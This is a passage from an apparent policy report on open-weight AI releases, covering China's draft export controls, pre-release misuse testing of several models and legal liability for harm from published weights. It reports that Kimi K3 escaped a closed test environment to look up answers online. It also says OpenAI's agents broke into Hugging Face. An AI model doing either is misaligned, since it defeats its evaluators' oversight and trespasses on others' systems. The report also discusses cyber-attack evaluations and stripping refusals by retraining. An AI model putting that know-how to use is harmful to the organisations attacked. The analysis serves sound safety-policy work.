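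The English translation makes the event look more like a permission than it was. The version Stan quotes says the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and the article's headline refers to clearance. The Chinese text says they completed the registration formalities and then completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. On that wording, the companies informed the ministry and went ahead, and no one granted them any rights or permission.

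Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a less certain case. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says the model was downloadable on 22 October, and Epoch AI had ranked it as the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks on the day of the announcement. If Z.ai had published the weights before then, they were already in the public domain and Z.ai had nothing to register. Yuyuan Tantian did not list Z.ai among the companies that had registered.

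### What the scholars proposed

Several Chinese scholars had called for much stricter rules. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a round table on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Cheung and Wang set them out:

| Kind of technology | Chen's proposal |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file with a regulator |
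| Strategic and frontier | Real export controls and a security assessment |
| Core to national security | No open release in principle, or only within a strictly controlled circle |

Huang Li proposes that the government draw up a negative list barring models that could help with weapons or hacking. A major state research fund supported the work, which shows that the authorities are interested in the subject but not that they accept the proposal.

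Chen's scheme first considers how advanced a technology is, while Huang's first considers what someone could do with it. Huang's is closer to a misuse review and would catch a small model with dangerous biological knowledge. Taken literally, though, it would also bar any model that can find weaknesses in software, which now includes most good open models. The government would have to set a limit on how much a model can help with misuse.

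The October draft resembles Chen's scheme in outline. Most models could still be exported freely, large ones would be restricted, and a few would be prohibited. The spokesperson described the approach as "tiered and classified management", the term that Chinese scholars use. But Chen wanted officials to assess a frontier model before its weights were released, while the draft would give its developer an automatic licence, which involves far less scrutiny. Chen's plan would also require more paperwork from developers of basic models than the draft would.

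The ministry's public explanation of its AI rules does not mention biological weapons, which were half of Huang's concern. The spokesperson justified the AI controls by citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and mentioned dangerous microbes only in discussing biomedicine.

Consultation with companies may partly explain the milder result. Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading firms. Liu Hongmei and Liu Jing, also of Dacheng, said that several AI entries had changed since a first version some months earlier, that the published policy reflected many of the companies' requests, and that the companies now mainly wanted clearer instructions on how to comply. The lawyers presumably advise such companies, but their account fits the draft, which restricts large models but exempts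 the way those companies usually release them.

### Is Beijing closing its models?

News coverage of the announcement split over this question. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented the draft as China's latest move to limit transfers of technology important to its security and its competition with Washington. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quoted Chinese analysts who thought the controls were necessary to keep core technology from flowing out, but expected them not to hinder international exchange.

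In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke takes a position between these views. She argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so. She worries most about the start-ups and research institutes abroad that have come to depend on that supply.

In a post, Yuyuan Tantian rejected the idea that China was closing its doors, noting that the ministry had written more about what it would leave alone than about what it would control. But the post also supports Thorbecke's reading. It describes the rules as part of building a national ability to manage technology trade, which would let regulators identify and cut off particular transfers that threaten national security.

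The evidence so far favours Thorbecke. A government that wanted to close its models would hardly have promised automatic licences for publishing them, and the strongest Chinese model yet came out less than three weeks after the announcement. But the ministries could end the automatic licences just by revising the catalogue again, and the spokesperson said they would keep adjusting it. By then, companies would be used to filing before each release, and officials would have contacts at those companies.

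The Chinese government could already stop a company from publishing weights "through legal or other means", according to Webster, who infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. But officials may not have examined these models at all, because before October no rule required companies to tell the Commerce Ministry about a release. Registration makes it harder for officials to say they did not know about one.

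### What might make Beijing refuse

Webster considers two events that could lead to a clampdown. One is that open models might help dissidents organise against the Communist Party. Webster thinks this unlikely, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. Chinese developers also train some political restrictions into the weights. Retraining can remove these, but running the most capable models at full capacity may require millions of dollars of hardware, and a dissident with that much equipment would be easy to notice.

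Webster takes cyberattacks on China more seriously. As models get better at programming and working alone, someone could use a Chinese model against Chinese banks or power stations. Webster called this "entirely possible" as a trigger but thought in August that it had not yet happened, and cited an American and British government assessment that leading Chinese models were well behind in cyber abilities.

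That reassurance has weakened since AISI's December tests, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed American model from June. The October draft also suggests that the ministries share Webster's concern, since the spokesperson cited attacks by non-state groups on Chinese infrastructure as the main reason for controlling AI technology. They have still chosen to allow open releases for now.

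If someone used a Chinese open model in a serious attack on a Chinese target, there would be great pressure to reconsider that choice. The ministries could then end automatic licences for models above a certain cyber ability, which would bring the rules close to what Chen proposed.

If officials told Alibaba not to release the weights of its next large model, foreigners might not know that the government had made the decision. Alibaba could announce that it was protecting its service revenue, as it did with earlier Max models.

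## Who tests a state-backed model for misuse before release?

China's registration duty doesn't require anyone to test a model for misuse. In other countries the developer, whether a company or a public laboratory, is usually responsible for this testing. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested an open-weight model days before its release, but the model came from a private Chinese company and neither government could stop the release.

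### What a review of open weights has to cover

In a misuse review, reviewers test a model before release and judge how much it would help people who want to do harm. If the developer plans to offer the model only as a service, they can test it with the same filters and refusals that customers will encounter. Meta did this for Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. In its April 2026 safety report, Meta said the finished system refused 98 per cent of one set of dangerous biology requests and 99.4 per cent of a set about chemical agents.

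Those figures would mean much less if Meta had published the weights, because people with a copy don't have to keep the safeguards. A review of open weights therefore has to measure what the model can do without safeguards. Meta estimated the upper limit of Muse Spark's abilities using a version it had not trained to refuse requests.

Reviewers of open weights also have to consider that, after publication, a group with money and specialised data can train the model to do one dangerous task better than it could at release. Reviewers can estimate this danger by trying such training themselves. Meta left this out of its April tests because it assumed that users would not have the weights. That assumption was reasonable for a model offered as a service, but the April report could not have justified publishing the same model's weights.

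Mistakes in the review also matter more when weights are open, because they can't be corrected after release. An outside team hired to attack Muse Spark found a handful of ways around its safeguards. Meta fixed most of them before launch and could fix the rest afterwards. Reviewers of open weights need to leave a margin for what they missed and for better tools that other people will write later.

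The review should also consider how much an attack would cost. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude, a criminal could make about seventy with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts only help the criminal if the model sometimes succeeds, so reviewers need to know how often it succeeds as well as how far it gets on average.

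### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus shows how a public developer can build misuse testing into its release process. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project with the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (2025) described the first version as the largest fully open language model to date. Version 1.5 followed in October 2026, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that can also interpret images and sound.

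*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that each candidate for release had to pass a manual evaluation. It covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, offensive cybersecurity, insurgency and disinformation. It also covered more ordinary harms, such as bad health advice and defamation of private people. The team gave some outsiders early access but did not publish its criteria for passing.

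Keeping such criteria secret makes sense, because a detailed list of dangerous questions could guide someone seeking the answers. But secrecy also prevents the public from judging how strict the test was. The models presumably passed, since the team released them, but nobody outside the team knows how much help with a weapon would have made them fail.

The team did publish scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Apertus answered 55.9 per cent of the questions correctly, while random guessing would score about 25. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model less than half its size, scored 70.0. Meta's Muse Spark scored between 85 and 90 per cent on the test's three parts. On this evidence, Apertus adds little to what people could already download, though knowing facts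 about weapons is much easier than making one.

Xu and colleagues present these scores confusingly. They group WMDP with tests of bias and toxicity, state that higher is better, and include it in an average. But a higher WMDP score is worse for misuse because it shows more dangerous knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 2.6 points higher than the previous version, which they counted as an improvement. The error is harmless for a model this weak, but a minister who looked only at the average for a stronger model could be badly misled about its safety.

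The Swiss team also publishes versions from earlier stages of training, including some from before the stages that made the model more cautious, so a review of the finished model alone would miss part of what the team releases. Similarly, Mistral's Large 4 became better at cyber tasks between its preview and its release, so a review of the preview alone would have missed that improvement.

People who download the final models must accept an acceptable-use policy, and Xu and colleagues can send updates to those who deploy them. If the team later found a serious danger, it could at least warn these users, but not people who got a copy from someone else.

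### K2 Think and unpublished tests

MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, did its own safety testing of K2 Think before releasing it. *K2-Think* reports an average score of 0.75 across four safety tests. The system was good at refusing plainly harmful requests but appeared weak against indirect attacks, in which a user disguises the request. The developers released the system to the public even though they wrote that it needed thorough improvement.

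The developers' average score of 0.75 is hard to interpret, because three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 would produce it, and the 0.3 might be the one that mattered. The results also mainly describe how the finished system responds to people, so they are more useful for judging the university's website than the weights. Although the score doesn't establish it, the release probably added little danger, because anyone could already download the Alibaba model on which MBZUAI built K2 Think.

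Abu Dhabi announced Falcon 40B without mentioning any misuse testing. TII may have run no tests, or it may have kept the results private. A government has more reason than a company to keep results secret, because its security agencies, which rarely publish their methods, may have helped with the testing.

Outsiders can't easily tell these possibilities apart. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy on advanced open-weight models, found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no commonly adopted standards. If every developer had to publish a summary of its tests, a missing summary would suggest that the developer had done none. Without such a rule, a developer's silence is only weak evidence about whether it tested the model.

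### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI came closest to a full review of open weights when it prepared gpt-oss, which it published in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

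This method covers both missing safeguards and further training by others, and it estimates marginal risk. But OpenAI could try only the training methods and data it had in 2025. A hostile government's weapons laboratory might have better data, and anyone may find better methods later. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it wanted to publish the model.

Meta's tests of Muse Spark gave a more worrying result. The model was well above human experts in its knowledge of biology and its ability to solve laboratory problems in the field. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk were the main people who decided how dangerous the model was.

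Meta also compared Muse Spark with three open-source models, which it did not name, on tests of the hardest parts of an attack.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

One open model had already matched or beaten Muse Spark on two of the three tests. If these tests are a good guide, releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added risk mainly in chemistry. Meta still kept the model closed, which suggests that it cared about the total risk as well as the added risk, or that it had commercial reasons.

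The decision lasted until 15 October, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version with 816 billion parameters. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had rated an updated version "high risk" before safeguards, this time in cybersecurity as well. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the company gave the open version additional safety training and that it met the thresholds for release. Meta promised a full evaluation report later.

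The announcement doesn't answer the most important question, which is why Meta considered the open version's risk acceptable. Meta had reduced the risk of earlier versions to an acceptable level partly by watching for users who repeatedly tried to misuse them. It can't do this with published weights, and other people can undo the additional safety training. Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the open version, or decided that other open models had caught up. It may also have changed its thresholds, since the framework now has a different name. The full report could show which of these happened, but Meta published the weights before the report.

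*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta plans to keep a stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Meta's refusal to publish Muse Spark in April now looks more like a delay than a lasting judgement about the danger. A delay can still help defenders and reviewers, but Meta is a weaker example of a cautious firm than it seemed in the spring.

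### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could attack computer systems. They published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August.

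One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. It uses 41 recent weaknesses in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models achieved it on average for 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

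The evaluators also had the model attack a simulated company network of about twenty machines, which takes 32 steps from first entry to full control. They estimate a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of theirs.

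One success in ten is too little evidence for a precise estimate. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it were 10 per cent, an attacker who made 22 separate attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it and gave it access to their networks. The simulated network used in testing had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. A real company would be harder to attack, because failed attempts might alert its security staff.

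The headline finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier is correct, but it makes the marginal risk look smaller than it was. The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability, but the public can only use those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of this testing. A criminal's best available alternative to Kimi K3 might therefore have been GLM-5.2, which Kimi K3 beat on both tests.

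The assessment was also narrow, covering only cyberattacks. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the evaluators could run, and they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They don't describe any attempt to train the model further, which would have been difficult without the weights.

Neither government had legal power over the release. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. The assessment gave companies and governments a few days' warning of what the model could do. If it had found something much worse, the two governments could have appealed to Moonshot or Beijing, but they would have had only four days to do so.

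### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot reduced the danger of its next model before release. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from parts of the training but kept general programming tasks. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model solved 81 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.2-point gain over Kimi K3, or about a sixth.

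Moonshot seems to have applied a marginal-risk test when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, trying not to give attackers more than they could already download. By Moonshot's count, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7 per cent. The full version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that, while the reduced version scored just below it.

This standard is vulnerable to the OECD's "boiling frog" effect, because each better model from a competitor lets Moonshot raise its own limit. Moonshot also designed the test and chose how much ability to remove. In AISI's December results, the reduced model performed about as well as a closed American model from June, which suggests that it retains considerable ability. Because Moonshot kept the general programming tasks, someone with suitable data might be able to restore part of what it removed through further training.

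There is no public sign that the Chinese government asked for the cut. Its draft limits for large models depend on size, training effort and rank, so the cut probably would not have changed how officials treated this model. Moonshot may have acted out of genuine concern or to avoid trouble with foreign governments. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew attention in August by escaping a closed test environment to look up the answers online, and that the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips.

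### Who tested what

| Model | Who tested it | Dangers tested | Main published result | Outsider with power to stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think (2025) | Its developers | Harmful requests, disguised requests | Average of 0.75, weak against disguised requests | None known |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Its developers, with early access for others | Biological, chemical, cyber and others | Released, criteria for passing kept secret | None known |
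| gpt-oss (2025) | OpenAI | Biological, cyber | Below o3 even after harmful training | None known |
| Muse Spark (April 2026, closed) | Meta | Biological, chemical, cyber | High biological and chemical risk before safeguards | None known |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Meta | Most severe risks in Meta's framework | Met Meta's thresholds, full report promised | None known |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | AISI and CAISI | Cyber | Below American models, above GLM-5.2 | Chinese government |
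| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Moonshot, later AISI | Cyber | 81 per cent on Moonshot's test | Chinese government |

The Chinese government is the only outside party in the table known to have the power to stop a release, and it isn't known to have tested either Kimi model. The British and American evaluators had test results but no power to stop a release. The teams that built the two state-backed models also tested them.

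### What the American review covers

In August 2026 the US government completed a framework for reviewing AI models before release. It grew out of a June executive order that called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so public knowledge of it comes from people who attended White House meetings with AI companies.

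According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the review covers the cyber abilities of closed, "state-of-the-art" models that could threaten national security. It excludes open-weight models, and it is unclear which models count as state of the art.

Tech Brew suggests that the government may see little point in reviewing safeguards that anyone can remove. That would justify not spending weeks testing an open model's refusals, but it wouldn't justify skipping tests of what the model can do, which matters more when the safeguards can be removed. A closed model's developer can also respond to a bad result after launch. The framework therefore seems to leave out the releases for which an early warning would be most valuable. The difficulty of testing can't explain the omission, because only weeks earlier CAISI had tested Kimi K3, whose weights were about to become public.

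The more likely explanation, according to Tech Brew, is that the administration wants to encourage American open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". A review that might delay an American release by a month would work against that aim when Chinese companies were publishing new models every few weeks.

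If the reported exclusion still applied in October, Meta could publish Muse Spark Open without going through the framework. The framework covers cyber abilities, so even a closed Muse Spark would not have been reviewed under it for biological and chemical risks, the subject of Meta's most serious finding in April. CAISI may still have tested the open version under a private agreement with Meta.

### When the sponsor is also the tester

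A government that funds, promotes and tests a model has a reason to want it to pass. A minister who has promised a national model by a certain date will not welcome a report that it could help someone make a weapon. The testers may work for the same minister, or need the ministry's money next year. Even without lying, they could skew the result by choosing easier tests, stopping early or accepting a borderline score.

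Companies such as Meta and OpenAI have the same problem, but a government can send its own evaluators to examine a company's model, and a court can order the company to hand over its records. It is harder to find anyone who can examine a government's model against that government's wishes. In Abu Dhabi, the same man chairs the laboratory's parent council and the body that supervises it. In other countries, a parliament or national auditor may be more independent, but few employ people who can test an AI model for biological risk.

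The Swiss government is somewhat removed from the tests of Apertus, because universities run the project and academics have reputations to protect. But the people who approve a release still belong to the project, whose aim is to publish the model. Giving outsiders early access helps if they are free to publish what they find, and it would help more if a bad finding could delay the release.

One sign of an independent review is that it sometimes stops a release. None of the three state-backed models that CNAS lists as closed is known to have failed a misuse review. No government has yet shown publicly that it would withhold a model it had paid for and promoted if its own testers found it dangerous. This doesn't prove that government reviews are weak, because most state-backed models are too limited to be very dangerous.

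Defenders of government testing can reply that only governments know enough about real threats. A company can measure whether a model answers difficult questions about viruses, but an intelligence agency may know that a particular group already has a virus and failed because it could not keep the virus alive. Help with that one step would then matter more than a high score on everything else. Government weapons laboratories can also use secret information to write tests that no company could legally write.

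This argument is stronger for biology than for computer security. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, was enough to show a clear difference between Kimi K3 and the best American models. Even in biology, Meta designed tests that led it to call its own model high risk, apparently without needing secret intelligence. A government might have found the danger greater or smaller than Meta thought, but Meta knew enough to be cautious.

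A model's sponsor doesn't have to be the one that tests it, even when the tests require secret knowledge. A science ministry can pay for a model while a security agency tests it, although both answer to the same cabinet. An ally can also do the testing. Joint testing is easier for Britain and the United States, which already share much of their intelligence, than for India or the UAE. Those two might not want to give a foreign agency early access to a national model.

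Secrecy also makes a poor review easier to hide. If a minister announces that the security services have tested a model and found it safe, voters can't check whether the testing lasted a day or three months. A company that made the same claim would face questions from regulators and rivals.

The American government has a related conflict of interest when it tests foreign models, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. CAISI's assessment found a Chinese competitor to be well behind American models. The finding is still credible because British evaluators shared the work, and the ExploitBench test is public, so other researchers can repeat that part. AISI also published its December findings on the next Kimi model, though they were unwelcome to sellers of American AI.

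## Who answers for harm from weights a government released?

Suppose a criminal group downloads a model that a foreign government's laboratory published after little testing. The group retrains the model to remove its refusals, breaks into an international hospital company and locks its computers. Its hospitals in Ohio, Leeds and Hamburg close for a week. Two patients die, and the company loses $50 million.

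The police may never catch the criminals, so the families and the company look for someone else to compensate them, or at least to explain the release. They can sue the laboratory, complain to a regulator or ask their own governments to press a claim. Citizens of the laboratory's country can question their government. Most of these routes would work differently if a private company had published the weights.

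### Suing the laboratory in the United States

The company's lawyers in Ohio would first have to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not normally judge another country's government. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (U.S. Code, *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*), a foreign state is immune unless an exception applies. The act also protects separate bodies that are organs of a state or mostly owned by one. TII would probably qualify, but Mistral would not, because the French state holds only a small stake.

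The closest precedent is Missouri's lawsuit against China over COVID-19, which alleged that negligence had let the virus escape from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In *State of Missouri v. The People's Republic of China* (2024), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the institute as part of the Chinese state and dismissed every claim about the spread of the virus.

The hospital company's best hope is the exception for commercial activity. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* (2018), a guide for judges, explains that courts look at the nature of an act and ignore its purpose. A government that buys boots for its army is acting commercially, because private companies buy boots too. Private companies also publish weights, so the hospital company could argue that the laboratory behaved like any other AI developer.

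The laboratory would reply that it gave the model away, so the release was not commercial. American courts have suggested that a donation to charity is not commerce, and have held that promoting a region's trade and investment is a typical government function. Releasing a free national model resembles both. No American court seems to have ruled on whether publishing weights for free is commercial.

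The licence might determine who answers for the harm. TII originally charged royalties on Falcon 40B, which looks like trade, but later released it under Apache 2.0, which looks more like giving it away. Falcon 180B falls in between because its licence limits hosting.

The hospital company could not base its suit on the laboratory's other sales, such as a paid chatbot, if its attackers had used the free download. In a similar case, an American who fell under a train in Austria tried to base a suit against the state railway on a rail pass bought from an agent in Massachusetts. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the sale of the pass had not caused the injury.

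A commercial act abroad must also have a "direct effect" in the United States, meaning an immediate consequence. The Eighth Circuit found no such effect from the virus, because Missouri lost money only after infected people carried it abroad and governments ordered closures. The hospital company's case looks weaker still, since the criminals deliberately retrained the model and chose their victim.

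Missouri's one surviving claim was that China had bought up the world's masks and sold poor ones to Americans, harming the state without anyone else having to act. In March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri more than $24 billion after China failed to defend itself. Dodge warns in *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* that the state may struggle to collect the money.

### Negligence and terrorism

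Another exception covers wrongful acts that cause death, injury or property damage in the United States. The Ohio hospital's harm occurred there, but most courts require the whole wrong to have happened there. An appeals court used this rule to protect Ethiopia from a suit by a dissident in Maryland who accused it of infecting his computer with spyware, because Ethiopia had allegedly planned and sent the spyware from abroad (Marzorati 2017, *D.C. Circuit*). Two more appeals courts have since taken the same approach (Martin 2021, *Hacks Dangerous to Human Life*). A laboratory that trained and published its model at home would have an even stronger defence than Ethiopia.

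The exception also doesn't cover "discretionary functions", meaning officials' policy choices. The Eighth Circuit rejected Missouri's negligence claims for this reason, noting that, as far as it could tell, Chinese law had neither required nor forbidden what the officials did. A decision to publish weights would usually count as such a choice. This defence would be weaker if the laboratory's own country had required a misuse review and the laboratory had skipped it, so governments have a small legal incentive to keep their release rules vague.

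Calling the criminals terrorists would not help much. The U.S. Congress created a terrorism exception in 2016 with *114th Congress Public Law 222*, but it does not cover claims based on an omission or "mere negligence". Martin wants courts to use that exception against states that sponsor cyberattacks, but this laboratory only published a model carelessly.

### British and European courts

British courts have become more willing to hear hacking cases against foreign states. In July 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled three to two in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026) that two dissidents could sue Bahrain for allegedly hacking their computers from abroad. The majority decided that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain, wherever the hacker is. Earlier that year, according to Lawfare, the High Court ruled against Saudi Arabia over spyware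 on another dissident's phone.

In both cases the claimants accused the state itself of hacking. The hospital in Leeds could not make that accusation, because the laboratory had no connection with the group that attacked the hospital.

The hospital might do better by suing the laboratory as a body separate from the government. Under Britain's State Immunity Act, a state-owned body with its own legal identity is immune only for acts done "in the exercise of sovereign authority". Companies publish language models every week, so a judge might well let the case proceed. The hospital would still have to prove that the laboratory owed it a duty of care and caused the damage.

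The families in Hamburg may soon also be able to claim under new EU rules on defective products, which are due to apply from 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. Under these rules, a developer cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that someone else contributed to the harm. But the rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the laboratory would again argue that it gave the model away.

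### Proving that the release made the difference

In most civil cases, claimants have to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose the criminals had a 90 per cent chance of success with the laboratory's model, and would have had a 50 per cent chance with the next best one they could download. If every attack that works with the weaker model also works with the stronger one, the probability that this attack needed the laboratory's model is

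(0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.44

The answer is less than half, so the claim fails, even though the release almost doubled the attackers' chance of success. If the next best model had given them only a 40 per cent chance, the answer would be 0.56 and the claim could succeed. In general, a claim can succeed only if the release more than doubled the attackers' chance of success.

This legal test applies the idea of marginal risk, so the OECD's "boiling frog" effect weakens it too. Each release in a series may improve too little on the last to count as the cause of the harm.

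The hospital company would also need evidence of which model the criminals used, and when the weights are published, the best evidence is on the criminals' own computers.

### If a company had published the weights

A private developer has no sovereign immunity, so a case against it would begin with what it did wrong. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that under existing law a court could find a developer negligent for failing to prevent a foreseeable crime, treat the model as a defective product, or hold the developer strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity. Nobody knows how judges would apply these doctrines to published weights.

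Gun cases offer a rough guide. The paper cites a ruling that gun makers could be liable in New York for shootings if they sold their products carelessly. But New York's highest court rejected such a claim in 2001, finding that the manufacturers did not owe the victims a duty to sell carefully. An AI developer would rely on that decision. The hospital company could answer that a developer can remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it, while a gun maker cannot build a gun that won't fire at people.

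Open licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage. That may stop a user from suing, but the hospital company never accepted the licence.

A lawsuit can burden a company heavily even if the company wins. Tech Policy Press reported that Florida and eight other American states sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. According to the Los Angeles Times, California also sued in November over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of these suits is about published weights, but they show that officials can take a large American firm to court within months and may force it to hand over internal records.

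Whether a claimant can collect damages depends as much on where the developer is located as on who owns it. Meta has offices and bank accounts that an American court can reach. Moonshot is also private, but it is based in China, and a claimant who won against it in Ohio might find it as hard to collect the money as Missouri has.

### What the EU can require

The EU's AI Act avoids much of the argument about immunity by regulating developers directly. It covers foreign developers that put a model on the European market, and its definition of a "provider" explicitly includes public authorities and agencies, whether or not they charge for the model.

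A public laboratory might still argue that it had not put anything on the market, because the act defines doing so as supply in the course of a commercial activity. Mistral could hardly make that argument, but a university with nothing to sell might, and the courts have not yet settled the point.

If a model's weights are public and its licence is genuinely open, the provider does not have to prepare the usual technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. TII's restrictions on use might disqualify Falcon from this exemption.

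The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models.

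Few state-backed models are likely to reach that limit. MBZUAI's largest K2 Horizon model appears from its name to use 23 billion parameters per token. By the usual estimate of training compute, it would cross the limit only after training on about 72 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross it after about 16 trillion, roughly the number Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. The strictest duties therefore probably apply to Moonshot but not to MBZUAI.

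A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, it encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code.

The act excludes AI used exclusively for defence or national security, and models developed solely for scientific research. The defence exclusion is meant for systems like the language model that the Indian Navy wants for its ships. A laboratory that lets anyone download its weights would struggle to argue that either exclusion covers them.

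If the laboratory in the example had broken these rules, the Commission could fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. For a laboratory that sells almost nothing, it would be €15 million, which a rich government could easily pay. The families in Hamburg would receive none of the fine. The Commission could also order the laboratory to withdraw the model, but the criminals would still have their copy.

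*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a California law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law defines large developers by their revenue, so it would not cover most state laboratories.

### When the release counts as the state's act

Germany, Britain or the United States could bring a claim against the laboratory's government on behalf of the victims. It is settled law that the acts of a state's organs, at any level of government, count as acts of the state, under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. If ATRC, the Abu Dhabi body that runs TII, approved a release, the UAE would be responsible for that decision. It is less certain whether the UAE would be responsible for a release by a state university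 such as MBZUAI. Moonshot's releases are its own acts unless Chinese officials directed them, and a permit alone would not count as direction.

Settled law also holds that the attack itself would not count as the state's act. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this did not make it responsible for their crimes without effective control over the operations. A laboratory that has never heard of the hackers is much further removed from their attack. A claimant would therefore have to argue that publishing the weights was itself wrongful.

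The most promising basis for holding a government responsible is the duty of due diligence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for not warning British warships about mines in its waters. It stated that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. The duty requires a government to make a reasonable effort to prevent harm, so a government does not breach it just because harm occurs.

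Some argue that this duty covers published weights, but the question isn't settled. The hackers worked from a third country on their own machines, so the laboratory's territory played no part after the upload. The government also knew only that someone might misuse the model. Some governments doubt that the duty binds them in cyberspace at all, and in 2015 a UN expert group listed a version of it as a voluntary norm.

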